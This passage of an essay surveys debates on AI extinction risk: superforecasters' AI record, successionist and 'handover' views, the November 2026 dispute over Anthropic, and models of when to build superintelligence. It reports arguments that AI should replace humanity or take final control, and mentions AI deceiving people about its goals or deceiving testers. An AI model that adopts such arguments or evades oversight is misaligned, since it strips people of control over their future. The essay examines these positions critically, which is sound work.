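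Koçak and colleagues are also more hopeful about research, writing that new evidence can settle forecasts and that tests can narrow causal disagreements. This is true in principle, but the adversarial collaboration gives reason to expect slow progress. After eight weeks, its participants could not find a question whose answer by 2030 would likely remove even a tenth of the gap.

### The superforecasters' record on AI

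Another way to judge the estimates is to see who has predicted AI well so far. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores.

Superforecasters in the same tournament also underestimated AI's progress on several other tests, so their forecasts of AI capabilities deserve less trust than their general record would suggest. One surprise alone would not prove that they are bad forecasters, because about one in every 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen.

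The implications for extinction risk are much less clear. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at 90%, so treating its arrival as certain raises their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13% in the simplified calculation above. An AI can win a mathematics medal without having dangerous goals or being able to kill everyone. The superforecasters may have been right that people would contain a dangerous system, even if they were wrong about mathematics.

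The error could still matter for timing. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450. If that date is too late by as much as their forecast about mathematics was, more of the danger they expected over the next thousand years would fall before 2100, and governments would have less time to prepare. A sceptic who accepts this should raise their estimate, though nobody can calculate by how much from the error about mathematics.

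The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much the accuracy of someone's forecasts about AI in 2030 should affect trust in their estimate for 2100. In its 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future but disagreed about extinction, so short-term accuracy may not show whose extinction estimates to trust.

Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test, but a year without the predicted event would be weak evidence against them. Suppose someone in November 2026 thought Shlegeris's 20% and an estimate near zero were equally likely to be right. If the event hasn't happened by November 2027, they should still think there is about a 44% chance that Shlegeris's estimate was right.

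## Would AI successors carry on what is valuable?

People who give odds of an AI catastrophe usually take it for granted that losing humanity would be one. *Successionists* do not. They think AI may or should replace humanity as the main bearer of value and power. Whether they are right depends on four questions that people often run together:

- Could an AI matter morally, so that its life could go well or badly for its own sake?
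- Would the AI systems that companies are likely to build matter in this way?
- Would those systems preserve what people value, such as friendship, curiosity and beauty?
- May anyone replace humanity without its consent?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can believe that a machine could be conscious and still expect the first superintelligence to feel nothing, care about nothing people value, and take power that nobody had the right to give it.

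### The successionist case

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared succession to parenthood. In *Mind Children* (1988) he pointed out that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture now changes much faster. Machines could inherit the culture without the genes. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give their machine children every advantage, then bow out when they have nothing more to contribute.

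Moravec thought individual people could also join their AI successors by being uploaded. He imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. The patient survives if a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, disagrees, citing the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a sophisticated form of suicide. Software can be copied, and if two copies were the same person and one died, that person would be both alive and dead. This is a good reason to hesitate before the operation, but it matters less for succession, because a copy that was not the original patient might still have a life worth living.

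Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single government that could decide otherwise, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will in time gain the most power. Many AI risk advocates make a similar forecast, and it does not show that the result would be good. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports that Sutton said on another occasion that human extinction would be acceptable if people were really "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

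Verdon and Bayeslord wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth, and add that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks". A fork leaves two branches, so this argument does not require either to die out. Verdon now says he wants people and machines to flourish together. But one branch often does badly, as the Neanderthals did when they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe.

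Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would hand the future to AI only if it were a *worthy successor*, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep discovering new kinds of value. Faggella thinks an unworthy successor would achieve none of what he hopes for, so he would rather see AI development slow down than race ahead. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025.

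### Musk and the "biological bootloader"

In August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped humanity was "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer by loading the operating system, which then takes over. Ginevra Davis begins *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, with that tweet. She treats the role Musk feared as a possible purpose, proposing that people may exist to create their successors.

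On October 5, 2026, Musk seemed to adopt the same idea when he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took the post to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who leads a policy team at OpenAI, also read it as a claim about a successor species.

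In *Handing over humanity*, the biotechnology writer Teslo (2026) thinks Musk has come to accept a possibility he once opposed, since he first became interested in AI to fight the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk has recast an old warning but is still worried about safety.

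Musk's post does not settle this, because he did not mention what happens to people afterward. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in a podcast interview broadcast on October 20 that AI still threatens human existence and that people cannot realistically control machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. He expects a superintelligence to observe people from a distance, much as people observe chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He wants developers to give AI curiosity and a commitment to truth, so that it finds human civilization worth keeping.

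Musk therefore seems to think people will lose control and to hope they will survive, which is different from welcoming their extinction. But an AI's curiosity would give people little protection, since biologists have killed a great many animals to study them.

### A civilization with nobody conscious in it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a "Disneyland without children", a society with great wealth and advanced technology in which nobody is conscious. If consciousness is what makes a life matter, such a society would be worth no more than an empty galaxy, however much energy it used.

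Most writers in both camps think a machine could be conscious in principle. David Chalmers supported this view by imagining a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behavior never changes, and it is hard to believe that their experience would fade while they kept insisting that nothing was different. The philosopher John Searle thought that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

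Even if Chalmers is right, the successors that companies build may not be conscious. Companies choose designs that do useful work, and nobody can measure whether a design also feels anything. The AI Frontiers essay cites evidence that models behave as if they experience pain and pleasure. But language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they would probably behave this way whether or not they feel anything.

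Verdon and Bayeslord's claim that "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones is true only if consciousness does some job that no unconscious process can do as cheaply. Leading theories disagree about this:

- **Global workspace theory** holds that a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many of its parts at once. This is useful, so competition might favor minds that do it.
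- **Integrated information theory** ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system. On this theory, ordinary computer chips have almost no consciousness whatever software they run, so a brilliant AI could take over the economy without feeling anything.

If the second theory is right, the market would favor zombies, and nobody would be able to tell from their work that they felt nothing. Programs already beat the best human players at chess and Go, and no one has shown that these programs feel anything. In a 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom worried that competing digital minds might drop everything that gave them no competitive advantage, including play, leisure and perhaps consciousness itself. Even a small disadvantage from feeling could be enough. If it made the ratio of unconscious to conscious minds rise by 1% a year, two populations that started out equal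 would differ by a factor of about 145 after 500 years.

Even if conscious minds outcompeted unconscious ones, they might not be happy. Pain evolved because it helps animals survive, and competition could also favor successors that suffer a great deal.

### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, "Value is Fragile", that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail. He gave the example of a mind that shares every human value except the desire for new experiences. It might find the best possible moment and repeat it until the stars burned out, which people would regard as a terrible waste.

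His claim depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose a future's value depends on n ingredients, such as consciousness, variety and affection, and that a successor preserves each to a degree between 0 and 1. If the ingredients simply add up, a successor that preserves each one 90% as well as people would keeps 90% of the value. But they might multiply:

V = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

With ten ingredients, the same successor then keeps about 35% of the value, and with 50, about 0.5%. If any ingredient is missing entirely, no value is left.

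Neither model is right for every ingredient. A future without music would be poorer, but one without consciousness would arguably be worthless. Yudkowsky's argument works even if only a few ingredients are as essential as consciousness, provided that an AI would be likely to miss one of them. Bensinger and colleagues make that further claim, writing that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals".

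Robin Hanson objects that this standard would condemn ordinary descendants too. People's values have changed enormously over the centuries, and they would probably keep changing for thousands of years even without AI. He thinks anyone who accepts human great-great-grandchildren with strange values should extend some of that tolerance to machines. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to freeze present values. But an AI would have feelings such as jealousy and grief only if training put them there. Human descendants have nearly the same brains as their ancestors, which is probably why readers still recognize those feelings in poems almost 3,000 years old.

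Successionists can take some encouragement from an experiment in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026), in which Naam let AI models edit the documents that set out their guiding principles. Every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and protect people more diligently. However, companies had already trained these models to be honest and helpful. The result suggests that models may endorse such values when they revise their own principles, but it does not show that they would act on them once they no longer needed people.

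### Consent and attachment

Even an excellent successor might have no right to take over. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), Jack Despain Zhou, who blogs as Tracing Woodgrains, wrote "I do not consent" in answer to those who would hand humanity's future to a machine.

The more harm a change would do, the stronger the case for asking people's consent first. A successionist could reply that nobody asks for everyone's consent to great changes, since Europeans never voted for the Industrial Revolution and future generations cannot vote on anything. But the inventors of steam engines did not propose to end the human species. Torres reports that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, suggested to the comedian Jon Stewart that people would come around eventually, but that prediction does not amount to consent.

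A requirement of consent would allow some kinds of succession. For example, people could freely choose to have fewer and fewer children and leave the world to machines they admired. Zhou would still object, because he thinks people are right to put humanity first, just as parents are right to put their own children first. He denies that there is any neutral standpoint from which to decide that something else deserves the future more.

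The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar attachment in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined benevolent aliens who decide, after an impartial study, that the universe would be better without people. He thought that anyone who sided with the aliens would misunderstand what loyalty is. Successionists regard this attachment as prejudice, and Larry Page is said to have called Musk a "speciesist" for it. The accusation is strongest if an attachment to humans leads people to mistreat conscious machines. It is weaker against people who only want humanity to survive, since they can refuse to be replaced without denying that machines matter.

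Zhou's argument also counts against some AI risk advocates. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhou replies that no such single will exists, even within one person, because everyone is made up of conflicting desires. A permanent settlement would therefore create permanent losers. Verdon distrusts central authority over AI for different reasons, but he and Zhou agree that nobody should hold absolute power.

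### Hendrycks on utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and has advised Musk's company xAI. In the AI Frontiers essay, published on September 9, 2026, he argues that the more dangerous successionists are kind people at AI companies who want to maximize happiness. His reasoning has four steps:

1. *Total utilitarians* want the greatest possible sum of well-being, and they count every conscious being's well-being equally, whatever its species.
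2. AI systems might be conscious, feel more pleasure for each watt of power and exist in far greater numbers than people. The greatest sum would then come from giving them nearly everything.
3. Many people who shape AI at the leading companies are utilitarians or lean that way.
4. They do not have to want extinction to be dangerous. They only have to think that an enormous amount of AI happiness is worth a risk of it.

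To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a utilitarian considers a galaxy of happy AIs 10,000 times as good as a future with only people in it. Gambling on the AIs then has a higher expected value than certain human survival, even if the gamble has a 99.9% chance of leaving nothing. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep people in control and utilitarian employees releasing an AI anyway because they trust its values more.

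The essay draws on "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss *super-beneficiaries*, minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do. They consider a compromise that gives such minds 99.99% of all resources and people the other 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing under this compromise. People would not be poor either, since a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output alone is about two billion times the power civilization uses today. Hendrycks calls the human share "a terrarium". He argues that people who see the division this way would choose the AIs if they could not have both.

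Hendrycks's evidence about beliefs inside the AI companies is much weaker than his philosophical arguments. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because AI will be fitter to survive, but these are one person's impressions. Hendrycks also lists which Anthropic leaders shared a house with, or married, prominent effective altruists, which hardly establishes what any of them would do. He suggests that some successionists keep quiet about their views, and he may be right. Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, posted successionist views and soon announced that he no longer worked there, which he blamed on the posts.

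In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion among effective altruists, one reader replied that their movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian may want people to survive and stay in charge because AIs might feel nothing, might suffer, or might fail to build a flourishing future. The same reader complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes its conclusions, and added that slave owners would have disliked them too.

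Another reader argued that even a successionist must first solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's happiness. Someone replied that an AI told to maximize its own well-being might do so very effectively while killing everyone. That is possible, but its developers would still have to reliably give it that goal, which is an alignment problem.

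Hendrycks recommends replacing utilitarianism with *Eigenism*, which gives more weight to beings one is more closely connected to. Critics in the discussion asked whether this would justify favoring one's own race or sex. One said that a table in the theory's founding paper gives the family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

Hendrycks is right that utilitarian calculations can favor terrible gambles. But his example works only if the choice is forced. When people can wait and learn more, a utilitarian has strong reason to preserve both humanity and the possibility of happy machines. His proposal that the government block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies would also require giving officials the dangerous power to judge employees by their moral philosophy.

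### Torres on posthumans

A month later Torres argued that the word "successionism" hides how common the wish to replace humanity is. Many people who reject AI successors, Torres writes, still want *posthumans*, radically enhanced or digital beings who would descend from present people. Torres describes a two-step plan to create posthumans and then let them replace the human species. On the *coexistence view*, people can take the first step without the second. Torres thinks this is implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and use up resources that posthumans wanted.

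Good evidence supports the first step. Sam Altman has written that people should merge with machines, and he signed up with a company that hoped to preserve his brain for uploading. Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help people transcend their physical limits, though he warned of the risks. The investor Peter Thiel would rather keep a body, but he wants technology to transform it completely. When an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure, he hesitated at length before saying yes.

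AI risk advocates write in similar terms. Toby Ord warned in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". Scott Alexander, in his October letter to Pinker, described a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI as a choice between endless childhood and an early grave. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers threats to any intelligent life that began on Earth, human or not. A future in which flourishing digital minds had replaced people might not count as a catastrophe by that definition.

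The evidence for the second step is much weaker. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky wondering aloud whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways", but that remark is not a plan. In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky worries about losing what people care about, and a strange digital descendant that kept it would not trouble him much. Being open to posthumans in this way does not make him an advocate of human extinction.

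Other AI risk advocates do not fit Torres's description at all. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, warns in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that machines combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence would allow "people to be wholesale replaced by digital systems". He wants developers to build controllable tools instead of such machines.

Torres's prediction that coexistence would fail deserves to be taken seriously, because it closely resembles the risk advocates' argument that a powerful AI would use up whatever people need to live. But someone who wrongly believes that humans and posthumans could live side by side is mistaken about the future and doesn't necessarily want humans to go extinct. Calling that person a "pro-extinctionist" obscures the mistake that Torres would need to correct.

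Views about successors therefore do not line up with views about speed:

| Person | Pace of AI development | Attitude to AI successors |
|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Verdon | Faster | Welcomes nonbiological intelligence, alongside people |
| Marc Andreessen | Faster | Wants machines that work for people |
| Daniel Faggella | Slower | Welcomes them if they are worthy |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Ban superintelligence research | Could accept strange minds that kept what people value |
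| Scott Alexander | Slower | Would trust a fully aligned AI to choose humanity's direction |
| Anthony Aguirre | Stop short of AGI | Wants people to stay in charge |

### Handing over control

Alexander's position differs from successionism in the usual sense because people would survive. Critics call it *handoverism*. The next table distinguishes it from ordinary automation and from replacement.

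| Arrangement | Who has the final say | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Automating tasks | People | They set the goals and can take the task back |
| Handover | AI | They live on, perhaps very comfortably, but no longer direct their civilization |
| Replacement | AI | They die out, or become something else |

Handover could turn into replacement if the AI changed its mind or had deceived people about its goals, since nobody could then overrule it. Supporters of handover accept this danger because they think the alternatives are worse. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying.

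Alexander discussed several versions of handing power to AI in his essay "Against Against Handover". In the version Teslo thinks he favors, people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *AI 2040*, a plan for a good future by Kokotajlo and others, also ends with people giving power to trustworthy AI systems. Alexander and Kokotajlo are both AI risk advocates, and their plans require alignment to succeed first.

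Teslo distinguishes handover from welcoming extinction, but objects that supporters of handover have not explained what democracy would mean under it or how most of humanity would agree to it. She also doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Connor Williams reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) that she estimates 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before her essay appeared, so the figure is best read as an impression.

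Some writers prefer AI control only to a worse alternative. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has argued that a takeover by one human might be worse than a takeover by AI. Hendrycks cites this as a sign of sympathy for handing control to AI, but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a dictator, not a democracy.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument reached a wider public on November 25, when Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic had told Mills that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She called this a common view inside the company. She also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

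Mills used Amodei's past remarks to link him to the view. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But Mills also included Amodei's remark that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

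Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his argument that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

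These accounts are less contradictory than they sound, since Amodei denied holding the view himself and some of his employees may still hold it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubted that the 2023 slide had gone through full corporate approval. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also rejected handover. Connor Williams does not believe Amodei, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

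The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction easily. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. But letting an AI decide who gets what in an economy is much closer to letting it govern, although Amodei had raised this as one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgments could come from human values.

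Two of Anthropic's rivals defended human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball told Axios that support for handover, or resignation to it, was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". On his team's blog, he had called this view the "silent consensus". *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) explains that posts on the blog give their writers' opinions, not OpenAI's.

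All these companies compete for customers. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), a week after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that act with less and less supervision. The criticism also applies to Anthropic. Amodei warned that AI should not build new generations of AI without meaningful human supervision, but Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

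People could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to supervise the machines that run them. A parliament might still vote, but on options that an AI had written and only an AI could assess.

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, hopes that monitoring and well-aligned AI systems can keep people in charge. He also thinks developers are on course to lose control, and that avoiding this would require limiting the pace of progress, which he does not know how to do. Mowshowitz concludes that no AI company has a workable alternative to handing control to AI. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence.

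## How can the same premises support both haste and delay?

Choosing not to build superintelligence would have downsides too, and Bostrom has weighed them very differently in two papers. In "Astronomical Waste", he put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he found that launching superintelligence fairly soon could be worthwhile even if it might well kill everyone. He still believed that AI could cause extinction. His conclusions differ mainly because in the second paper he counts only people alive today.

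### A simple model of delay

Suppose people can build superintelligence as soon as possible or do more safety work first. The better choice depends on five quantities:

- **V** is the value of a future in which things go well.
- **p₀** is the chance of catastrophe without a delay.
- **p₁** is the chance of catastrophe with a delay.
- **s** is the share of V that AI successors would still achieve after a catastrophe for humans.
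- **C** is the cost of the delay.

A catastrophe destroys (1 − s)V, and a delay lowers the chance of losing that amount from p₀ to p₁. Delay is therefore better when:

(p₀ − p₁)(1 − s)V > C

The three cases below are only an illustration. In each, V is 100 and C is 2.

| Case | p₀ | p₁ | s | Gain from lower risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | Delay |
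| Valuable successors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | Haste |
| Low risk | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 | Haste |

Three people who agree that superintelligence is near and will be immensely powerful could each accept the assumptions in a different row of this table. Even in the first row, haste is the better choice if C is more than 10 or if waiting lowers the risk by less than two percentage points.

### Whether delay would make AI safer

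In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett of Mechanize disputes p₀ and p₁. He writes that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would not meaningfully reduce that risk. Like other optimists about alignment, he expects wide use to reveal faults that developers can then fix, as happened with elevators and anesthesia. He sees no evidence that language models' good behavior is feigned.

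A commenter on Barnett's post, titotal, pointed out that people adapt more easily to gradual change than to sudden change, so this argument from adaptation seems to favor steady progress over acceleration.

In the model, Barnett's two claims reduce the benefit of delay in different ways. If alignment is easy, p₀ is small, so delay can remove little risk. If delay is useless, p₁ equals p₀, so the gain is zero even when the risk is 50%. Someone can therefore be very frightened of AI and still oppose a pause.

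A badly designed pause could even raise the risk. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt, Dwarkesh Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" and argued that stopping could make an AI takeover more likely. Bostrom lists several ways a pause might raise the risk. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

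Paul Christiano has an answer to Patel's question. He told Patel in November that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies could no longer slow down if their own models misbehaved. He compared reckless development to a coin flip. With V, C and s as in the table's first row, a pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 50% to below 48%.

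### The lives that waiting would cost

Barnett's other main argument is about C. He expects advanced AI to speed up medicine so much that a delay would lead to many deaths. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people who might have lived would die in the meantime.

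Bostrom gives the number of deaths from disease, aging and other causes as 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. With a world population of 8.2 billion, Barnett's two examples come out as follows:

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 10 points | 820 million |
| 10 years | 620 million | 1 point | 82 million |

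Barnett's figure of "nearly a billion" is too high at this death rate, but both of his conclusions hold. The harm and benefit of delay are equal when each year of delay lowers the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. That threshold would be lower if AI could prevent only some of these deaths.

This arithmetic can also support caution. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is unsure how much to worry, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. The case for such work is that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected lives. About as many people die worldwide in seven weeks, so a seven-week delay that achieved the same reduction would save roughly as many expected lives as it lost.

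Barnett has two reasons for leaving out the distant future. Experts cannot reliably predict what a housing policy will do in 20 years, so he gives little weight to forecasts about billions of years. He also thinks the argument in "Astronomical Waste" applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas an AI that killed humanity could build a civilization of its own. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which means s is high in the model.

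The second reason is fragile for anyone who counts the distant future. Suppose V is 10²³ future lives, C is a billion lives and waiting lowers the risk by ten percentage points. Haste is then better only if AI successors would achieve all but a ten-trillionth of V, and nobody could know that. Barnett's argument therefore depends on his further claim that the effects of a delay would probably fade over time.

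Guy Raveh, another commenter, suggested speeding up specialized tools such as AlphaFold while slowing down language models, which might deliver the medical benefits without the danger. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on much more than research. Extra research money in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines needed other industries that did not exist yet, including large plants for liquefying helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to help with all of this work, and thinks the same usefulness makes them dangerous. He may be right that the largest gains need such agents, but every life that a specialized tool saves in the meantime reduces the harm of delaying them.

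### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

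1,400 × (1 − x) > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait for the surgery to become safer. Bostrom's formula for the delay that maximizes life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The rate at which safety work reduces the risk is r, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

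| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little. If it improves very fast, the work is soon done. The longest delays come in between.

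However, the formula greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the population a year, because most people alive today have decades left. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages, but a realistic figure would still be measured in years.

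In Bostrom's fuller models, people's caution about risking their lives lengthens the best delay. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Anti-aging treatments that arrived before superintelligence would also lengthen the best delay, because more people would live through the wait. The best delay is shorter if quality of life would be much better after superintelligence.

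Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help, so he expects a burst of progress. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. That requires a developer with enough of a lead to stop. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, and an intelligence explosion could leave little time between AGI and full deployment.

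Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality. Critics there replied that living people care about what happens after they die, so even an analysis of their interests should include the future. Others said the paper ignores outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. In the delay model, such an outcome would make s negative, and an s of −0.5 raises the gain in the table's first row from 10 to 15.

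### Accelerationists who accept a large risk

Some people want speed even though they expect considerable danger. In *Winning the power to lose* (2025), AI researcher Katja Grace wrote that the stakes of AI risk put most people on the same side, since everyone would benefit from a great future and from not being dead. Adam Kaufman objected in the comments that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of aligned superintelligence. Others, who may agree with them about every probability, would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even if the alternative was utopia.

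Logan Riggs replied that such a gamble makes sense for someone who will otherwise die within a year, but most people can wait for better odds. Another commenter noted that forecasts of earlier AGI have weakened the selfish case for haste, because more people can now expect to live long enough to see it anyway.

A follower of Nick Land who posts as lumpenspace accepts the risk for a different reason. The chance that humans will stop being the most intelligent species is "quite high", lumpenspace wrote, but a silent universe without intelligence would be the real disaster, and AGI makes that less likely. In the model, lumpenspace has a high p₀ and an s close to 1. Anyone who thinks the successors would be better than a good human future has an s above 1, and would oppose delay even if waiting itself did no harm.

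People who care mostly about their own survival may also accept large risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. Better safety methods might then not reduce the total risk, because such people could respond by deploying AGI sooner.

Someone can accept the risks of building AI without wanting to build it as fast as possible. Dario Amodei leads a company that builds frontier AI even though he estimates the danger to be high, but in September 2026 he called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" its development, according to Franzen (2026), *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

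### Häggström on risking everyone's lives

The delay model adds up gains and losses but does not account for who agreed to the gamble. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi that reaches a drawbridge as the span begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, and any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives.

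Häggström compares the taxi driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He grants that a new AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes. But eight billion lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and unlike the driver, Altman has not asked the people at risk.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept, and set his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a model, and that current tests cannot show this, partly because a capable model might deceive its testers. He concludes that building ever more powerful AI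 without meaningful guarantees is "morally impermissible".

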